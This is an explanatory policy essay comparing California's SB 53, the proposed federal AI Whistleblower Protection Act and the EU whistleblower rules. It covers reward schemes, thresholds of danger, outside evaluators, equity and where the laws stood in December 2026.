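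Rule 21F-17 would be easier to transfer than the awards. It doesn't require a fine to share with the whistleblower or proof that a prediction was right, and it already covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up any whistleblower award. But Congress would have to write an equivalent provision to cover warnings about dangerous models, and Sayidali and colleagues say the current AI bills lack one.

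### Whether to pay AI whistleblowers

The best argument for rewards is that AI employees have a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. An award of that size would require sanctions of about $6.7 million at the SEC's highest rate, or $20 million at its lowest. The prospect of a large award would also attract lawyers who work for a share of it. This would help employees who cannot pay by the hour, and it would give lawyers a reason to turn away hopeless claims.

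Ganz and Koch do not recommend rewards. They would rather ensure that a whistleblower recovers her lost equity and, ideally, double her lost pay. They also think people stay silent mainly because they believe nobody will act. Money does not change that belief, and they point to the European Union's rules, which require a reply within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. For frontier AI, ensuring a response seems a better priority than offering rewards, since an award is of little use if no agency can act on the warning.

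One objection to rewards is that they invite weak tips. The SEC's experience partly supports this. Two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and more than 14,000 the year before. The tax authority, which has its own reward programme, told Congress that the burden of its purely speculative claims far outweighs any benefit. The SEC can bar people who make three frivolous award claims, but it barred only five in 2025. Lawyers interviewed for *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) say AI is leading to a surge of tips, though they expect some "compelling" cases to come of it.

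Two prolific senders are a nuisance, but they distort the totals more than they discredit the programme. Dey and her colleagues found that better rewards led to better cases. But weak tips about AI would be harder to screen. A clerk can discard thousands of near-identical complaints about the stock market, while only a specialist can tell whether an alarming test result means anything, and governments employ few of them.

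Companies also worry that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. When the SEC still published figures on this, about four in five of the insiders it had paid had first raised the matter internally or knew that their managers were aware of it. They are not a typical group, because they had all won awards and the SEC may pay more to people who report internally. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that rewards generally lead employees to keep problems from their managers.

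The SEC also gives employees time to report internally first. If an employee reports internally and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime does not get ahead of her. Compliance officers and internal auditors, whose job is to find misconduct, usually have to wait 120 days after reporting internally before they can qualify for an award, unless they need to prevent substantial harm to investors or the company is obstructing an investigation.

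AI safety researchers are in much the same position as those auditors, and a waiting period would discourage them from saving up bad test results to report to the government for an award. But four months is a long time in this industry. If OpenAI cut its testing of GPT-4o to a week, as Florida alleges, a researcher who objected on the first day would have seen the model released long before she could qualify for an award.

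## Laws written to protect AI whistleblowers

Few AI researchers would report a danger for a reward if their employer could lawfully fire them for it. California's SB 53 has protected some safety staff at frontier developers since January 2026. In August 2026, the European Union extended its general whistleblower law to breaches of its AI Act. A broader bill has been before the US Congress since May 2025 but has not passed.

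### Who may report what, and to whom

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reprints the act's whistleblower chapter. The chapter protects only "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a developer's breach of its other duties under SB 53, such as the duty to follow its published framework.

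A safety researcher clearly qualifies. An engineer who trains models or builds products may not, even if she is the first to find a problem. She can still use section 1102.5, the general statute that Devin Kim relies on, but it covers only reports about breaches of law.

A covered employee can make a protected report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. An employee who warns the office of a danger that involves no violation of law may therefore have no protection. Ali found the same gap in other states' laws.

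The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just frontier developers. It would cover the engineer at Larkfield, which sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines, but SB 53 would protect her only if Larkfield trained models of frontier size.

The bill covers breaches of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Finally, it protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, and sets no minimum amount of harm for these reports. This last category would have covered the memo about foreign spies that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's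 board members, but not the planning document he sent to outside researchers.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while technically obeying it. An employee can report to an authority without telling her employer first. For general-purpose models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025.

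| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU Directive with Article 87 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business | Current and former workers, contractors' staff, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants |
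| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a danger; security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authority, supervisor or responsible colleague | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, supervisor or responsible colleague | Employer, national authority or EU body; the public in limited cases |
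| Burden of proof | Employee shows that the report contributed to her punishment; employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Same as SB 53 | Employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm; employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds |
| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
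| Internal channel | Required of large frontier developers | Not required | Required of employers with 50 or more workers |

The European burden of proof favours employees most, because an employee wins even if the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a report played any part in the dismissal, whereas an American employee would lose in that case.

SB 53 is better for an employee who needs help quickly. A judge can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the whistleblower rules, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would deter the employee's colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An engineer on an H-1B visa may have only 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, so an order giving her the job back could be worth more to her than damages three years later.

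The federal bill would be slower. An employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, and could take her case to a federal court, with a jury, only if the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation-safety law, which allows only 90 days to file with the department. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving employees six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the court action. An employee who relied on it could miss the 90-day deadline.

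The federal bill also doesn't require companies to set up an internal channel for reports. SB 53 requires large developers to have one that lets covered employees report anonymously. The developer must update those employees every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. SB 53 doesn't require the channel to be under independent control, so OpenAI could apparently keep sending reports through its legal team.

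Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises this requirement, since rights are of little use to employees who don't know about them.

### An engineer who expects a $200 million attack

An engineer on the safety team of a large frontier developer in San Francisco is testing a model that the company will release in two weeks. She concludes that the model could help a moderately skilled criminal wreck a group of electrical substations. She expects such an attack to cause about $200 million of damage but few injuries. No law forbids the release. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then writes to California's attorney general.

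SB 53 does not protect this warning. The damage she expects is a fifth of the act's $1 billion minimum for property, and she does not expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if she thinks the model could enable six such attacks, she cannot add up their damage, because the minimum applies to a single incident. If she expected $1.2 billion of damage from a single attack, she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the model could carry out the attack without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. This is because SB 53 counts a model's expert help only when it is for a weapon of mass destruction. Section 1102.5 does not protect her either, because the company has broken no law.

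The federal bill would probably protect her if it were law and she sent her warning to the right place. An attack on substations endangers public safety, and her test results make the danger specific. Her manager's inaction gives her reason to believe that the company has not responded. But if she wrote to California's attorney general, she would have to argue that he runs a "law enforcement agency", because "the Attorney General" in an act of Congress normally means the federal one. Writing to a member of Congress would be safer. Her case would also be weaker if the criminal planned to steal $200 million from a cryptocurrency exchange instead, because the company could say that this threatened investors' money and not public safety.

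If she worked in Paris, she would be protected only for reporting a breach of the law, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and it sets no minimum in euros. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards could break that rule, even though no law forbids the release itself. If the company had tested the model carefully and installed reasonable safeguards, and she just thought the remaining risk was too high, the Directive might not cover her.

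Now suppose the company promised in its framework to give outside experts four weeks to test the model's hacking abilities, but gave them only one. In California, the engineer can now report the company, because breaking the framework breaches SB 53 however much damage the attack would do. A colleague outside the safety team can report it under section 1102.5. The engineer should mention the broken promise in her letter, because a letter that describes only the danger might not be protected.

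The broken promise matters less under the federal bill, because the duty to follow a framework comes from state law. It would still help her argue that the company had not responded appropriately to the danger. In Europe, the broken promise would be evidence that the company had not properly mitigated the risk, especially if the company had signed the Code of Practice and was using its framework to show compliance with the AI Act.

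So California's law gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is harder for an engineer to show that she reported a breach when the promise is vague.

### How large the danger must be

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's threshold, "substantial and specific danger", to California's. They point out that Congress has used this wording for decades to protect federal civil servants, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

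In 2003 Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and a busy parkway safe. Her agency dismissed her the next year. She got her job back in 2011, after a federal appeals court twice returned her case to the board that hears such disputes. The court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse, had also complained about understaffing, but she lost because Georgia's statute required a violation of law.

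California's threshold usefully limits how often employees can hand company secrets to officials, and it matches the risks that SB 53 requires developers to manage. But although a number looks more certain than a word like "substantial", an engineer can rarely tell whether an attack would cost $800 million or $1.2 billion. She can judge much more easily whether a danger is serious and her evidence is specific, so the federal wording is the better test. However, Chambers waited more than six years after her dismissal to benefit from it.

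### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The federal bill adds to that test by requiring an employee who reports a danger to reasonably believe that somebody has failed to respond to it appropriately. In their analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, call this condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and that the response was inadequate, and that because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, an employer could cite almost any measure, however superficial, to show that it had responded.

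They may overstate the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting such a failure. She does not have to prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate. There is also a reason for the condition, since every frontier model poses some danger and developers publish long documents about it. Without the condition, the bill might protect an employee who told a regulator about a danger her company had already disclosed and was handling well.

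But the condition does the most harm to an employee who reports early. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, and the manager fires her two hours later, the company has not had time to fail to respond, so it can argue that she never reported such a failure. She would have been safer if she had waited for the company to ignore the problem.

The condition also revives an argument about SB 1047. A jury needs some idea of what an adequate response would have been to decide whether an engineer reasonably thought her company's response inadequate. This is easier than deciding whether the company was negligent, because her belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. But both sides would probably still need experts, and deleting the words would avoid much of that dispute.

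### Evaluators from outside the company

Developers increasingly ask independent organisations to test their models before release. Gitau and colleagues argue that the evaluators at these organisations are among the people most likely to notice that a company has published only its best results or designed a test to make a model look harmless. But the federal bill would not protect these evaluators against the developer, because they work for the testing organisation.

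If a member of Apollo Research's six-person team inside OpenAI reported OpenAI to the US attorney general, and OpenAI pressed Apollo to dismiss her, the bill would help her. Apollo is her employer, and the bill does not require the wrongdoing to be Apollo's own. But the bill would not stop OpenAI from ending Apollo's access to its models. That may be the more likely punishment for an evaluator, and it would affect all her colleagues too.

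Unpaid testers have even less protection. The bill defines an employer as somebody who pays the worker, so a security researcher who tests a model without pay in exchange for early access is neither an employee nor a paid contractor. SB 53 excludes all outsiders, paid or unpaid. The EU Directive covers volunteers and people who work under the direction of a company's contractors or suppliers. That should include many evaluators, but an organisation that tests a model without a contract for services might not fit either category.

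Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about one, and would let organisations bring claims. But developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and a company that feared a lawsuit every time it ended a testing partnership might start fewer of them or choose testers it expected to be discreet. This objection would be much weaker if the law required outside testing, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers.

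### Equity in a private company

The federal bill would give an employee who wins her case twice her lost pay, but it does not mention equity. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, with half of it in equity, and wins her case two years after her dismissal. She would get about $1.1 million if only her salary counts as back pay, or about $2.2 million if her equity counts as well.

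The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment", which could apply to a company that cancelled a former employee's vested shares or excluded her from a share sale. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might accept this reading or might dismiss the value of a private company's equity as too speculative. They want one sentence added saying that taking back equity can be unlawful retaliation.

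The sentence would still let companies cancel equity after serious misconduct, since it would apply only to punishment for a protected report. Companies may object that they need that power, but a better objection is that the shares would be hard to value. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between late 2024 and March 2026, so the date a court used would matter a great deal. Congress could avoid the problem by letting courts order the company to return the shares instead of paying their value.

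SB 53 does not settle the question either. It bans retaliation without listing its forms, and it mentions equity only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which does not count a fall in equity's value as property damage.

### Breaches of state law

The federal bill covers only breaches of federal law, although states have passed most of the rules aimed specifically at AI developers. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws too, and to name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. Otherwise, an employee who reports that her company has broken its framework would have to rely on state protection, which varies with where she works.

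Most frontier developers are based in California, whose statutes already protect such reports. This makes the gap less important, though less so for employees who work for these developers from a state like Georgia.

Covering state law would require federal officials and judges to interpret a growing number of state statutes, which Gitau and colleagues accept would complicate the law. Such coverage would also be awkward for members of Congress who want to override those statutes. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the gap would shrink, because breaking a safety framework would violate federal law.

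### Newspapers, contracts and trade secrets

Neither American text protects someone who goes to the press. The federal bill copies the danger test that helped Teresa Chambers, but not her freedom to speak to a newspaper.

The EU Directive protects public disclosure in limited cases. An employee can usually go public if she has already reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within the time allowed, normally three months. She does not have to wait if the public is in imminent danger, or if she has good reason to think the authority would do nothing or her employer would punish her for reporting to it. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar rule for the federal bill.

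Publicity sometimes works, as it did when Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. But a journalist cannot always tell which technical details would help an attacker, and published information is very hard to withdraw. A rule like the EU's is a reasonable compromise, though a three-month wait is too long for a model that comes out in two weeks. The engineer with the $200 million warning would have to rely on the rule's exception for imminent danger.

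Contracts can also stop someone from making a report that the law would protect. SB 53 bans developers from even adopting a contract that prevents a protected disclosure, much like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The federal bill provides only that employees cannot sign away their rights. An employee who doesn't know this may still obey her non-disclosure agreement, so Sayidali et al. and Gitau et al. want Congress to add a ban.

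Trade-secret law may also limit the federal bill, which protects a "lawful act" of providing information. If an engineer shares confidential test results to report a danger that breaks no law, the immunity in the 2016 trade-secrets act may not apply, because it covers only suspected violations of law. Her employer could then argue that her disclosure was not lawful, so the whistleblower bill does not protect her. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat the bill's purpose of protecting warnings about dangers that break no law. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

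Under the EU Directive, an employee may lawfully reveal a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe that doing so is necessary to expose a breach and she meets the Directive's other conditions.

SB 53 instead limits what officials can do with the information. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security before passing a report to the legislature, the governor or federal authorities. This should reassure companies, but the public may never learn what an employee reported.

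SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer doing secret work for the Pentagon might therefore argue that its contract forbids employees to tell California's attorney general about a danger in that work.

### Why opponents of regulation support the idea

Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants Congress to override many state AI laws, is a sponsor of the whistleblower bill in the House. He said that people who identify threats from AI must be able to "speak up without fear of retaliation". The bill's original Senate sponsors were three Republicans, Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

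By 2024, people on different sides of the AI policy debate already supported whistleblower protection. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote an article in TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo that year. Both supported such protection, although they disagreed about how dangerous AI was likely to become.

The bill appeals to people who dislike regulation partly because it does not tell developers how to train, test or release a model. It creates no licence or new agency. Unlike SB 1047, it would require little of a company that never punishes anyone for a report. People who think the dangers are exaggerated can also support it, because employees' reports would give Congress better evidence for deciding whether to regulate. In a statement published by Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued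 that employees know first-hand about practices that may endanger the public and national security.

The bill's protection for people who report security lapses should appeal to politicians who worry most that China will steal American models. The bill also takes a familiar form, since Congress has repeatedly protected whistleblowers one sector at a time, including nuclear workers in 1978 and airline workers later, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains.

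A consistent opponent of regulation could still object that the bill defines AI so broadly that it could cover a bank that uses a model to detect fraud. They could also object that if courts must decide what an appropriate response to a danger is, companies may treat their rulings as safety standards. The bill's supporters have a good answer to the first objection, which is that a bank's employee would be protected only for reporting a breach of federal law, a security lapse or a serious danger. The second objection is another reason to delete the disputed words.

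### Where the laws stood in December 2026

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but which a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. No public account appears to name anyone who objected. Senators can object privately, so the public may not find out whether the problem was the bill's content or an unrelated dispute.

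Grassley and Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so Sayidali and colleagues saw it as the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the original whistleblower bill already covered independent contractors. In early December, it was unclear whether the final defence bill would include the amendment.

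If it is not, the whistleblower bill will lapse with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That should help a bill with three Democratic sponsors, but the party will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June, included whistleblower provisions before they divided it into separate bills. One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, could indirectly weaken California's protection. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Even if SB 53's whistleblower chapter survived, an employee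 could not rely on her company's breach of a state duty that no longer applied. Trahan's November revision would avoid this by letting more protective state laws stand.

Utah came close to passing a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee unanimously, but in February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died there. The administration opposed the whole bill, so the letter is weak evidence of its views on whistleblower protection.

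In the EU, Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office's tool opened about nine months earlier, so people who used it before that date could not rely on Article 87. The Directive might still have protected them if their report also concerned an area such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive takes effect mainly through each country's own statute, which still causes difficulties. In March 2025 the EU's highest court fined Germany, Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Estonia for adopting theirs late. Countries can decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports and how severely to punish retaliation. Some national statutes list the EU laws they cover, so those governments may need to add the AI Act. An engineer employed in San Francisco can send the AI Office useful information, but if she were fired for it, she probably could not use a European statute to get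 her job back.

Nobody outside the California attorney general's office knows how often employees have used SB 53's protections. No employee appears to have brought a public case under the whistleblower chapter by early December, and the reports are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information about the reports the office has reviewed.
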